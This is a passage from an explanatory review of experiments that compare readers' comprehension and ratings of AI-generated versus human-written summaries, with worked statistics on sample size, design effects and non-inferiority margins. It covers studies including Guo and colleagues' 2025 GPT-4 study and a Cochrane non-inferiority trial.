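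Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 4 points. Then SD / difference is 7.5, its square is 56.25, and they need about 880 readers per group. Because the formula squares the ratio, halving the difference takes four times as many readers:

| True difference | Readers per group |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 63 |
| 10 points | 142 |
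| 4 points | 883 |
| 2 points | 3,533 |

A standard deviation of 30 points is realistic for a short test. With three questions, a reader can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even if every reader had a 60% chance of getting each question right, their scores would have a standard deviation of 28 points through luck alone. With ten questions it would be 15 points, so a study with a longer test may need far fewer readers.

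Having each person read both kinds of text also reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can compare each person's scores across the two. *JudgmentLens* (2026) did this with 16 people to test an AI tool for understanding court judgments. They averaged 8.81 on comprehension with the tool and 7.75 with an ordinary PDF. The 95% interval for the difference works out at about −0.1 to 2.2, so the tool might have made no difference or helped considerably. The researchers reported that people had a better experience with the tool, but did not claim that it improved comprehension or that it was equivalent to the PDF. Sixteen people were too few to show whether comprehension had improved along with experience.

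When people read both kinds of text, the order also matters. Everyone in the study by Chan and colleagues read expert-written summaries first and personalised ones later. The researchers chose this order because questioning a chatbot might teach people skills that would help them with the expert-written summaries. However, practice with the test could have raised scores on the personalised summaries. The usual solution is counterbalancing, in which half the readers start with each kind.

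### Several answers from each reader

The formula above counts readers, each with one average score. Studies often report the number of answers instead, which can make them look larger than they are. Researchers learn less from ten answers by one person than from one answer by each of ten people, because a careful reader will tend to do well on all ten questions.

The design effect shows how much this matters:

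design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per reader, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one reader's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

The Gemini study collected 49,582 answers from 4,563 readers, or about 11 each. If ρ, the correlation between answers from the same reader, were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, and the answers would be equivalent to about 25,000 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to one answer per reader. The researchers accounted for this correlation by calculating each reader's accuracy before comparing the groups.

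Answers about the same text also resemble each other, since readers struggle with the same badly explained passages. The Cochrane trial used three reviews, so recruiting more people would have made the results for those three pairs of summaries more precise but added very little evidence about how AI-assisted summaries of other reviews would perform. Researchers would need to test more texts to find that out.

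### Choosing and reading a non-inferiority margin

Researchers may want to show only that a generated text is not much worse than a human one, because it is cheaper or quicker to produce. They can test this with a non-inferiority trial, whose margin is the largest loss in comprehension or recall they would accept in return. They have to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always find one wide enough for the text to pass.

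Suppose that the margin is 10 percentage points of tested comprehension. These invented results show how to read the interval for the AI score minus the human score:

| Difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 to 3 | Non-inferior |
| −6 | −9 to −3 | Non-inferior, although significantly worse |
| −4 | −12 to 4 | Inconclusive |
| −16 | −21 to −11 | Worse by more than the margin |

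In the second row, the AI text is clearly worse, but the whole interval lies above −10, so the loss is within the limit the researchers had agreed to accept. In the third row, the difference is not significant, but the trial hasn't shown non-inferiority, because the data are compatible with a 12-point loss.

The Cochrane trial also used a margin of 10 for comprehension. According to ISRCTN, AI-assisted summaries would pass if comprehension was "not more than 10% worse". This wording is slightly ambiguous. If readers of the human summaries scored 80%, the passing score for the AI-assisted summaries could be 70% (10 percentage points lower) or 72% (10% lower). Either allowance is generous, at more than twice the average 3.9-point gain from simplifying a text in the Gemini study.

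A wide margin also greatly reduces the number of readers a trial needs. If the two texts are equally good, the sample-size formula can be used for non-inferiority by replacing the difference with the margin. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a margin of 10 takes about 142 readers per group, while a margin of 4 takes 883. Researchers who can run only a small trial may therefore be tempted to choose a margin that is easy to meet instead of one that readers would accept.

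If people guess, rush or find every question easy, the scores of the two groups move closer together. This makes it harder to show that one text is better, but it can make it easier to show non-inferiority. The Cochrane trial's plan guarded against some of these problems by excluding people who spent less than ten minutes on a summary and its questions or gave inconsistent answers.

A finding of non-inferiority applies only to the outcome measured. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, another non-inferiority trial, people rated from 1 to 10 how well the summary had informed them, how easy it was to read and whether the level of detail was right. The questionnaire had no questions about the content, so the trial could not show how well people understood it.

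### The order of rating and testing

When readers rate a text after a quiz, their rating partly reflects the quiz. Readers can tell from the questions what the researchers wanted them to learn, and those who struggled may decide that the text was harder than it had seemed. In Griffin and colleagues' study, a description of the test alone changed students' judgements.

In the study by Guo and colleagues, people answered the comprehension questions before they rated the summary's simplicity and coherence. Taking the quiz first should bring ratings closer to scores, so this order probably made a gap between them harder to find, which slightly strengthens the evidence that there was one. However, the quiz could correct only the impressions of readers who noticed they were struggling, because someone who confidently chose a wrong answer had no reason to lower their rating.

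Some questions about perceived ease refer to the quiz. Participants in the Gemini study reported how easy or difficult they had found it "to answer the previous 2 questions", based on their understanding of the text. Their answers reflect the whole task, so they don't isolate how easy the text felt to read.

One test can also affect the next. Zhi and colleagues asked for free recall first, then showed people the documents' titles, and finally gave them factual statements to judge, so that the earlier tasks would not give away answers to the later ones. Guo and colleagues tested free recall after the multiple-choice questions, which people had answered with the summary in view. Those questions had shown people the correct answers among the options and given them a reason to reread the relevant sentences. If this helped both groups remember the same points, it would have reduced any difference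 in recall between them.

Rating the text before the quiz can still cause a problem, because asking readers how well they understood it may prompt them to think about it again. Researchers can measure the effect of order by randomly assigning half the readers to rate the text before the quiz and the other half to rate it after. Ratings given before the quiz show how the text seemed to people who, like most readers outside an experiment, had only read it.

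## The 2025 study in which ratings and comprehension came apart

The main evidence for a gap between readers' ratings and their understanding of generated text comes from a study that Guo and colleagues posted in May 2025. Readers rated GPT-4's plain language summaries about as highly as human-written ones but answered fewer questions about them correctly. The evidence for lower comprehension comes from few readers, but it is stronger than the evidence that the ratings were equal. The paper also contains two conflicting statements about recall.

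### Seven versions of each summary

The researchers drew 50 abstracts at random, each with its human-written summary, from the collection that Guo and colleagues had published in 2022. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of each abstract. Its instructions were to imagine being a skilled scientific writer, read the abstract carefully and rewrite it in plain language. The six versions differed in the criteria that the prompt added:

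| Version | What the prompt added |
|---|---|
| No criteria | Nothing |
| Informativeness | Include the methods, main findings and conclusions, and omit no critical details |
| Simplicity | Use simple words, short sentences and little jargon, and add background where it would help |
| Coherence | Put the information in a logical order, preferably the order of the abstract |
| Faithfulness | Match the abstract's findings, methods and claims, without substituting information |
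| All criteria | All of the above |

Some of these instructions may have made the summaries worse for lay readers. Scientists write abstracts for other scientists, so keeping the abstract's order means keeping one that suits experts. Including every critical detail is also likely to make a summary dense. The results therefore describe what GPT-4 produced from these particular prompts, and the same model might have produced better summaries from a different prompt.

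GPT-4 also had less information than the human writers, who were usually the paper's own authors and knew the whole study. The researchers limited its output to 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the length of the longest human summary, so it had room to write more than a typical human writer did. The human-written summaries were the shortest of the seven versions.

### What the readers did

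The readers were 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They completed 1,346 sets of answers, about nine per person and just under four for each of the 350 summaries. Nobody told them who or what had written a summary. Each set of answers had three stages:

| Text in view | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Summary | State familiarity with the topic, answer three multiple-choice questions, rate simplicity and coherence, answer an attention check |
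| None | Write down everything remembered from the summary |
| Summary and abstract | Rate informativeness, background information and faithfulness |

All five ratings ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. For background information, readers judged whether the summary added necessary and relevant context that improved their understanding. For informativeness, they judged how well it captured the abstract's content.

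The three multiple-choice questions asked why the researchers had done the study, how they had done it and what they had found. The attention check was much easier. It asked for the main topic of the text, and the wrong options were unrelated words that sounded like the correct answer. For a summary about breast milk, the options might have been "milk", "silk" and "mill".

Many of the answers were probably careless. When Guo and colleagues applied stricter checks on attention and completion time, only 459 of the 1,346 sets (34%) remained. They report the same overall pattern of results in this subset, which is somewhat reassuring, but it contains only about 66 sets per version and little more than one per summary.

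The scores were also low for an open-book test on a short text. The paper charts 1,337 of the sets by number of correct answers. Pooled across all seven versions, the average score was 54%, and readers got every question wrong in 16% of the sets. Careless reading could explain the low scores, as could questions that some of the summaries did not answer.

### Ratings, comprehension and recall

Readers did not rate any generated version above the human one on any of the five qualities, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The study is therefore not evidence that people prefer generated summaries. If anything, the ratings fit a slight preference for the human summaries, although readers may have had no preference.

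The version written to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. The request for extra background might have made those summaries longer or added more ideas to follow. The low ratings could also be due to chance, because one of the seven versions had to come last and the ratings were close together.

The study's central result is that readers of the human-written summaries answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly than readers of the AI-generated ones. This result compares group averages. Individual readers who gave higher ratings still tended to score somewhat higher.

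The paper reports free recall inconsistently. In the results section, the differences between versions are not significant, and readers of some generated versions recalled slightly more than readers of the human one. In the discussion, Guo and colleagues write that accuracy and "free-text recall rate indicated significantly better understanding" of the human-written summaries. Anyone who read only the discussion would think that people did better on two separate tests after reading the human-written summaries.

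The results section is more reliable than the discussion here, because it reports the comparison itself, while the discussion only summarises it. According to the results, the evidence of poorer understanding comes entirely from three questions per summary, which people answered while they could still see the text. The only test of what they remembered without the text showed no clear difference.

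The recall test scored answers by word overlap, which was too crude to show that people remembered the summaries equally well. The paper's chart of recall rates puts about 73% of answers in the two highest groups, 0.6 and 0.8, but hardly anyone could reproduce 60% of the words of a summary this long from memory. The program probably calculated what share of the *reader's* words appeared in the summary, though some readers may have copied the text despite instructions not to.

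If the score did work this way, it was a poor measure of how much people remembered. A reader who wrote only "Zika virus in milk" could get full marks, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in memory between the versions.

### Twenty-one readers for each version

The study collected 1,346 sets of answers, but according to the paper, each participant evaluated only one version. If the 150 participants were divided evenly among the seven versions, each version had about 21 readers. Comparing the human summaries with the generated ones therefore also means comparing one group of about 21 people with other groups of the same size.

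Groups this small can differ considerably by luck. If a group of 21 happens to get three people who answer 90% of questions correctly instead of three who answer 30%, its average is about 9 percentage points higher (3 × 60 / 21), even if the summaries are equally good. This assumes that everyone reads the same number of summaries.

The design effect gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With nine summaries per reader, it is 1 + 8ρ. The paper gives no value for ρ, the similarity between one reader's scores, so it has to be assumed. A value of 0.2 seems reasonable for a group that mixes careful and careless readers. The scores in the pooled chart have a standard deviation of about 34 points, which makes it possible to estimate how large a difference between two versions would have to be to reach significance:

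| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent scores per version | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 192 | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 107 | 9 points |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 74 | 11 points |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 46 | 14 points |

With ρ at 0.2, a human lead of 8 or 9 points would appear significant if all the scores were treated as independent, but not after allowing for the small number of readers. Guo and colleagues give the group averages only in a chart, so it is hard to tell exactly where the real lead falls in this table.

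Their method of comparing the versions probably did not solve the problem. They used paired t-tests, which compare matched values. Since different people read different versions, the natural match is between two summaries of the same paper. This removes the effect of some papers being harder than others, but not the effect of one group having better readers, who would raise scores across papers. The researchers did allow for differences between readers in the regression models they used to relate scores to ratings.

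Having six generated versions also helps less than one might expect, because all six are compared with the same human-written summaries, read by the same 21 or so people. If those readers happened to be unusually careful, the human version would have an unfair advantage in every comparison.

The phrase "only one version" in the paper's description of its design might instead mean one version of each study's summary, so that the same person read a human summary of one study and a generated summary of another. Differences in ability would then mostly cancel out, and the comprehension result would be considerably stronger. The raw data would show whether any participant read both kinds of summary.

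### Where the questions came from

Guo and colleagues had Llama 3 write the comprehension questions so that GPT-4 would not be tested on questions it had written. They published the prompt but did not say which text they gave Llama 3 with it. There are three possibilities, and each affects the result differently.

Llama 3 may have worked from the scientific abstract. If so, this should have favoured the generated summaries, because GPT-4 used the same abstract and was more likely than a human author to cover the same points. A lead for the human-written summaries would then be more impressive.

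If the questions came from the human-written summary, they would have favoured its readers. For example, a question about why the researchers did the Zika study might depend on the outbreak in Brazil, which GPT-4's summary might not have mentioned.

The remaining possibility is that each summary had its own questions. If so, the seven groups took different tests, and a lower score could simply mean that Llama 3 wrote harder questions about the generated text.

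A third of each score depended on knowing how the researchers had done their study, which a lay reader seldom needs to know in detail. In a later test designed by Chan and colleagues, medical annotators kept questions about a study's motivation and results but left out details of its methods. Separate scores for the three questions in the 2025 study would show whether readers of the generated summaries had missed the findings or only the procedure.

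The human-written summaries were also the shortest, so part of their lead may have come from answers being easier to find with the text in view, rather than from better explanations. Finding answers more easily would also help a reader at home. Guo and colleagues say they do not know which features of the human summaries made the difference, and they suggest investigating sentence structure, word choice and the order of information.

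### How equal the ratings were

Guo and colleagues describe the generated summaries in their abstract as appearing "indistinguishable from human-written ones" in readers' ratings. But they did not test for equivalence, and showed only that most of the differences were not significant.

With so few readers, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point and ρ was again 0.2, two versions had to differ by at least 0.46 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For comparison, Chan and colleagues found a significant difference in simplicity of 0.29 points (4.50 against 4.21) between two kinds of summary. They had only 50 readers, but each reader rated both kinds.

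The researchers also corrected for making many comparisons. They compared six generated versions with the human summaries on five ratings, and without a correction, one or two of these 30 comparisons would probably be significant by chance. The correction reduces false positives by requiring stronger evidence, which also makes it easier to miss a small but real difference in ratings.

Ratings and comprehension may not have diverged, because a study can find a significant difference in only one of them even when the true differences are equal. If human summaries were better by 0.3 standard deviations on both measures, the differences would be about 10 percentage points of accuracy and 0.3 points on the rating scale. With the equivalent of 74 independent scores per version, each difference would have about a 45% chance of being significant. If the two outcomes are independent, about one study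 in four (0.45 × 0.55) would find a significant difference in comprehension but not in ratings, and could mistakenly report a gap between the two.

Guo and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the difference in comprehension was larger than the difference in ratings. Such a test would require putting both differences on the same scale.

### What the study still supports

If a journal had relied only on these ratings to decide whether to replace its human-written summaries with GPT-4's, it would have found no clear reason to keep the human-written ones, even though people who read those answered more questions correctly. The ratings might have favoured the human-written summaries slightly, but too weakly for the journal to act on.

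The comprehension result is moderately good evidence that people found it harder to answer questions from GPT-4's summaries than from those written by experts. The evidence would be stronger if the same readers had seen several versions, or if the paper had identified the source of the questions. The study gives no good reason to think people remember less from generated summaries.

The study also tested only one model, GPT-4. OpenAI released it in 2023, and several generations of models have replaced it since. We can't infer from the result how well people would understand a summary from a current model, particularly if the model had the full paper to work from or a person checked its draft.

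### Later work by the same group

Guo's *publications*, the lead author's online list of papers, includes the study only as a preprint, a paper posted before a journal has published it. Chan and colleagues, whose team includes Guo, still cited the preprint in May 2026.

Guo has since described the finding more cautiously. The abstract for Guo's February 2026 talk in *The AI Disruption Speaker Series*, at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, says that generated health explanations do not "reliably improve human comprehension" compared with expert-written ones, which would be true even if people understood both equally well. Guo also blamed the gap on evaluation and training methods that favour surface quality. The 2025 experiment could not establish this, because it compared finished summaries from a single model and did not vary its training.

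The study by Chan and colleagues is a follow-up to the 2025 study, not a replication. They compared personalised summaries with expert-written ones partly because the 2025 result suggested that the expert-written ones would be hard to beat. Each of the 50 participants read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot questions about the abstract, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then used the conversation to write each person a new summary. Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 out of 12 for the personalised summaries and 9.03 for the expert-written ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.21 to 1.39. Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower. Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities the researchers asked about.

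This reverses the direction of the 2025 comprehension result, but too much changed between the studies to say why. The model was newer and had access to each reader's questions. The readers had also discussed the abstract before they saw the summary, so some of what they knew may have come from that conversation.

The generated summaries were also shorter this time, averaging 285 words compared with 398 for the expert-written ones, whereas in the 2025 study the human-written summaries were the shortest. In both studies, people did better on the shorter texts. Neither study varied length on its own, so length may explain some of the apparent difference between human and machine writing.

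## Trials in which generated text was understood as well or better

In most other experiments that tested readers, people understood the generated text at least as well as the comparison text. Not all of these results conflict with what Guo and colleagues found in 2025, because several of the trials used a comparison text that was harder to understand than a plain language summary.

### Human plain language summaries

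The Cochrane trial is the closest match to the 2025 study because it also used experts' plain language summaries for comparison. In September 2025, Devane and colleagues randomly assigned 465 adults to read three AI-assisted summaries or the three published human summaries of the same reviews. Among the 453 who met the trial's conditions, readers of the AI-assisted summaries answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, and readers of the human summaries answered 89.0% correctly. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 percentage points, so the AI-assisted summaries would have passed even if the trial had allowed a loss of 2 points instead of 10.

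The researchers based their conclusion on the upper end of this interval. If the difference is the AI score minus the human score, as the protocol defined it, a loss would show at the lower end. Both ends are so close to zero that using the lower end would not change the conclusion.

This is strong evidence about those six texts, but just asking ChatGPT for a summary would not produce the same texts. Under the protocol, Devane and colleagues gave the model the full review, or its main sections if it was too long, whereas in the 2025 study GPT-4 received only the abstract. The prompt set out Cochrane's standard sections, a word count for each and an eighth-grade reading level. Two experts then checked the draft and could request up to three rounds of changes. An expert made the final edits, and a member of the public checked that the summary explained its medical terms. People found and corrected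 numerical errors during this process.

The trial therefore tested the combined work of ChatGPT and several people. The protocol also called for measuring how similar the final text was to the first draft, to help show how much the editors contributed.

A ceiling effect may also have hidden a difference between the summaries. The researchers had expected an average score of about 80%, but readers scored about 90%. According to the ISRCTN registry, the trial admitted only people who rated their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher. Weaker readers might have found one version harder than the other.

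Readers did not rate how easy the summaries were, so the trial provides no direct evidence about whether perceived ease matches understanding. Their reported trust was about the same for AI-assisted and human summaries, as was their comprehension. They could not tell the two kinds apart, attributing 56.3% of the AI-assisted summaries and 55.4% of the human ones to AI.

Another trial covered 18 Cochrane reviews instead of three, but only collected opinions. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, two lay people and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated each summary on scales from 1 to 10. ChatGPT's summaries scored about one point higher for information and two points higher for readability than the researchers' summaries.

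### Technical originals

Most technical texts have no plain version, so readers must often choose between the original and a generated version. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Google researchers recruited 4,563 people to read texts from one of six subject areas outside their own field. Participants read the original, Gemini's simplified version, or both. The researchers had refined the simplification prompt over 824 rounds, using other Gemini models to score each attempt for readability and agreement with the original.

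With the text in view, readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). Each question had five options, so after the usual correction for guessing, readers seem to have known about 30% of the answers with the original and 35% with the simplified version. Scores may have been low with both versions partly because the paid survey participants were in a hurry.

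The simplified texts also made a better impression. On five-point scales, readers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.24 points and the ease of the task by 0.33. These changes did not always match the changes in accuracy:

| Subject | Gain in accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 14.6 points | Rose significantly |
| Finance | 5.5 points | Rose significantly |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 points | Rose, but not significantly |
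| Law | 3.5 points | Rose significantly |
| Biology | None reported | Rose significantly |
| Literature and philosophy | None reported | Rose significantly |

The overall result gives a rough estimate for the last two subjects, biology and literature. The six groups were about the same size, so their changes should average about 3.9 points and total about 23.4. The four reported gains already add up to 27.4, so the other two changes must add up to about −4, or −2 points each on average. Readers in both subjects became more confident, although their accuracy probably didn't rise and may have fallen slightly.

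This is the trial's best evidence that readers' impressions can improve when their understanding does not, but it is not very strong. Each subject had only about 130 readers per version. The interval for the biomedical gain ran from 8.7 to 20.6 points, and if the others were about as wide, the trial could easily have missed a true gain of a few points in biology. The smaller gains in law and aerospace could also be due to chance, though the paper describes them as significant.

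The test for confidence also seems to have been more lenient than the test for accuracy. The researchers counted each reader once for accuracy, but the overall interval for confidence, 0.21 to 0.27, is so narrow that they probably counted every answer separately. That would make a change in confidence more likely to appear significant.

The researchers conclude that a rise in confidence is a poor proxy for a rise in comprehension. Their data support this for comparisons between subject areas, but for biomedical texts both measures rose, and accuracy rose a lot. The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about a disease that combines lung scarring with emphysema. Gemini had replaced "gas exchange is impaired" with a plain statement that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly.

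In the same passage, Gemini described an "increasingly recognized" condition as becoming more common, which is a different claim. A reader could answer the question correctly and still believe this error.

### Hospital discharge letters

Hospital discharge letters are also technical, since doctors write them largely for other doctors, but patients have to follow the instructions in them. For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), Bert, Rosset and colleagues wrote a letter in Italian about an invented patient with chronic lung disease and had GPT-4 rewrite it in simpler language. They collected their data in 2023 and used GPT-4's text without editing it.

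Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, who read a longer version and took a slightly different test, the median was 4 out of 6 with GPT-4's letter and 3 with the original. Both groups also rated GPT-4's letter easier to read. Its median rating was 4 out of 5 in each group, while the original's was 1 among the adults recruited online and 2 among the students.

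The researchers assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even. This is less secure than randomisation, but having an odd or even age is probably unrelated to how well someone understands a letter. Other weaknesses matter more. About a quarter of the adults in the first study did not finish the comprehension section, and the people who marked the open-ended answers could know which letter each reader had seen. Both studies also used a letter about a single case, so the results could depend on how badly that letter was written.

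GPT-4's letters did not score as easier on an Italian readability formula, so the formula did not measure whatever helped readers. The prompt had asked for simpler language, clearer organisation and explicit explanations, and the formula can't measure the last two.

The rewriting helped people without a healthcare background more than those with one. After adjustment for other differences, scores were 1.67 points higher with GPT-4's letter in the first group and 0.46 points higher in the second. Lay readers of GPT-4's letter had a median score of 3.5, slightly above the median of 3 for people with a healthcare background who read the original.

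A smaller German experiment tested understanding more thoroughly. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people who act as patients in medical training. Each read a discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and answered open questions with the text in view. Two clinicians checked the answers against a list of points that a patient should understand, without knowing which letter each answer came from.

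| Result for each point | Original letter | GPT-4's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Partly stated | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Missing | 34.8% | 24.3% |

With GPT-4's letters, people fully stated 40.2% of the points they had to explain, up from 32.4%, and 51.0% of the points they only had to repeat, up from 44.4%. The largest gain was for medication, from 50.8% to 66.9%. The smallest gains were for advice on lifestyle and managing the disease.

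However, the comparison was slightly too favorable to GPT-4. The researchers had listed 72 points, but GPT-4 left five of them out of its letters, and the researchers excluded those five from the scores for both versions. This makes sense for testing which text explains the same information better, but patients who receive only GPT-4's letter would not learn the missing points.

A rough estimate can be made by putting the five points back and assuming that readers of the original would have fully stated them as often as the other points. The original's score would stay at 38.5%, while the score for GPT-4's letters would fall to about 42.5%. This would shrink the letters' lead from about 7 percentage points to 4, so their omissions would offset much of their advantage in clarity.

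In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) asked 314 patients in Milan to compare radiologists' reports with ChatGPT-4 versions of at most 50 words. Patients gave the short versions a high rating for comprehensibility 68.1% of the time and the originals 40.4% of the time. The study had no comprehension questions, so it can't show whether the short versions explained more or only contained less that could confuse patients.

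### Legal and historical summaries by people

In *Translating Legalese*, 120 people each read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions. For each decision, they received at random either GPT-4's summary or one by legal professionals from the website Justia. The Justia summaries fall between a technical original and a plain language summary. Readers named the area of law correctly in 96% of answers, so that question could not show which summaries were understood better.

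The other question asked which way the court had decided. Readers answered it correctly about 80% of the time with GPT-4's summaries, around 11 points more than with Justia's. After the usual correction for guessing, around 60% knew the answer from GPT-4's summary and 38% from Justia's. Readers also judged GPT-4's summaries clearer.

Justia's summaries were a weak comparison for lay readers. A readability formula placed them at university level, while the researchers had asked GPT-4 to write for seventh-graders (aged about 12 or 13). They had also told GPT-4 to persuade the reader that the court's conclusion was right, which may have made the conclusion easier to spot. The experiment shows that people understood a plain generated text better than a difficult human one, but it gives little evidence of how GPT-4 compares with a lawyer who is trying to write plainly.

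Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, used human texts that were easier to read. Their first experiment compared an expert blog post on the 1919 Seattle General Strike with a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 193 readers recalled more facts from GPT-4o's summary, by 0.48 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the summary would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the blog post about 63% of the time.

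But the researchers had given GPT-4o the test questions and answers and told it to include the information readers would need, so that both texts would contain the same basic facts. GPT-4o could therefore build its summary around those facts, while the historians who wrote the post did not know what the questions would be. This advantage may explain the result more than GPT-4o's writing does.

The second experiment was fairer. About 1,900 people read about the Seattle strike and a student protest movement, in either GPT-4o summaries or Wikipedia articles that the researchers had shortened. GPT-4o did not have the questions when it wrote the summaries, and the researchers used only questions that readers could answer from every version. Readers of the generated text again did better, by 0.48 standard deviations, whether or not they knew that AI had written it.

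The matching results don't rule out that seeing the questions helped in the first experiment, because the human texts and the readers also changed between experiments. ChatGPT also drafted the questions for the second experiment, and its wording may have been closer to GPT-4o's summaries than to Wikipedia's. With only three questions on each of two events, a few sentences that contained the answers could have changed the scores considerably. Still, this is the best evidence here that people can remember more from unedited generated text than from human writing for a general audience.

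### Summaries of full texts, and readers of different ability

People can also read a summary instead of a longer text. Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, had 195 people aged 18 to 22 read passages from the ACT, a US college admission test. Participants read one passage without AI and others with different AI tools, one of which replaced the passage with a GPT-4 summary. After each passage, they answered the ACT's ten questions on it without being able to look back at the full text.

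The researchers divided the readers by ability in two ways, with very different results:

| Group | Full passage | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median on the full-passage quiz | 44.9% | 55.4% |
| At or above the median on that quiz | 82.5% | 66.5% |
| Below the median on past admission tests | 66.2% | 61.5% |
| Had not taken an admission test | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| At or above the median on past admission tests | 76.5% | 67.6% |

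In the first two rows, weaker readers gained from the summary and stronger readers lost. But the researchers used the same quiz to divide the readers and to measure how well they did without AI. Some people had low scores because they guessed badly or got a hard passage, and they would probably have done better on the next passage whether or not they read a summary. Some people with high scores had been lucky and would probably have done worse. This effect, called regression to the mean, could produce the same pattern even if the summaries made no difference.

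Past admission tests avoid this problem, because people took them before the study. When readers were grouped by their scores on those tests, all three groups did worse with the summary than with the full passage, though the difference was significant only for the strongest readers. The averages for all 195 people work out at about 69% with the full passage and 62% with the summary. The study is therefore decent evidence that stronger readers understand less when a summary replaces the text, but it gives little reason to think that weaker readers understand more.

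A loss is unsurprising because the questions covered the whole passage and a summary must omit some of it. Ratings of the tools' effectiveness did not differ between the ability groups, so they did not show that the tools suited some readers better than others.

One tool, a chatbot that discussed the full passage with readers by asking questions, did help weaker readers on both divisions. But this tested conversation as well as text, so it doesn't show that weaker readers understand generated summaries better.

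### Why these results differ from the 2025 study

The trials differ in their comparators and in how many texts they used:

| Study | Comparator | Source texts or topics | Comprehension of the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | Plain language summaries | 50 | Lower |
| Devane and colleagues | Plain language summaries | 3 | About equal |
| The Gemini study | Technical originals | 31 | Higher |
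| Bert and colleagues | Discharge letter | 1 | Higher |
| Holderried and colleagues | Discharge letters | 3 | Higher |
| *Translating Legalese* | Lawyers' summaries | 15 | Higher |
| Karell and colleagues | Blog post and Wikipedia | 2 | Higher |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the generated text was compared with. Both discharge-letter papers and the Gemini study found that generated text was better than a document written for specialists, a comparison the 2025 study didn't make. The result for legal summaries fits the same explanation, because the human versions were hard to read. The Wikipedia result is harder to explain this way because Wikipedia's editors write for the general public, though they don't aim for the simplicity of a plain language summary.

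That leaves the Cochrane trial, which used the same kind of comparator as the 2025 study and found no loss of comprehension. Human checking could explain the difference, because experts revised the AI's drafts in the Cochrane trial and nobody revised GPT-4's in the 2025 study. But no group in the Cochrane trial read the unedited drafts, so it can't show what the checking achieved. Correcting a wrong number makes a summary more accurate but not necessarily clearer. The experts' other edits, or the model's access to the review itself, may have mattered more for comprehension.

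Newer models may also write clearer summaries, but the use of an older model cannot fully explain the 2025 result. GPT-4 wrote the generated texts in both discharge-letter papers and in the legal experiment, and people understood them better than the originals or the lawyers' versions. So GPT-4's writing was not hard to understand in general. It may still have been worse than an expert's plain summary, and later models may write summaries as good as the expert's. Testing this would require giving readers an old and a new model's version of the same text, which neither these trials nor the later study of GPT-5.2's personalised summaries did.

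The choice of questions affected several of these results. It favoured the generated text in the first history experiment and in the German study, which dropped the points that GPT-4 had omitted. It probably favoured the originals in the Gemini study, which makes the gain there more convincing. In the Cochrane trial, both versions followed the template behind the questions, so neither had an obvious advantage. The source of the questions in the 2025 study is unknown, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lower comprehension there came from missing content and how much from unclear writing.

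Differences between readers are hard to separate from differences between tests. The average score was 54% in the 2025 study and 89% in the Cochrane trial, but the Cochrane readers may have been more able or more careful, or their questions may have been easier. The Italian study suggests that background knowledge matters when generated text is compared with technical text, but Karell and colleagues found that people at every level of education did better with the generated text. Reader ability could explain the conflicting results only if weaker readers have more trouble with generated text than with a plain summary written by a person, and neither study shows whether they do.

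The 2025 result may partly be due to chance, since perhaps only 21 people read the human summaries, compared with 225 in the Cochrane trial. However, the 2025 study covered more texts, using 50 papers compared with only three reviews in the Cochrane trial.

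## Whether ratings predict comprehension

In the 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, readers who rated a summary higher tended to answer more questions about it correctly. Readers also understood the human-written summaries better than GPT-4's, but their ratings did not reflect this. These results are compatible because ratings can reflect differences in comprehension between readers without reflecting differences between kinds of summary.

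### Readers, texts and systems

Someone who asks whether ratings predict comprehension could mean any of these questions:

- **Readers:** do people who rate a summary higher also score higher on it?
- **Texts:** do summaries with higher average ratings also have higher average scores?
- **Systems:** if people rate one source of summaries above another, such as one LLM above another LLM or a human writer, do they also understand its summaries better?

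The answers can differ. Suppose that three people read system A's summary of a paper, three others read system B's, and all six answer the same questions, with these invented results:

| Rating | Score with system A | Score with system B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% |

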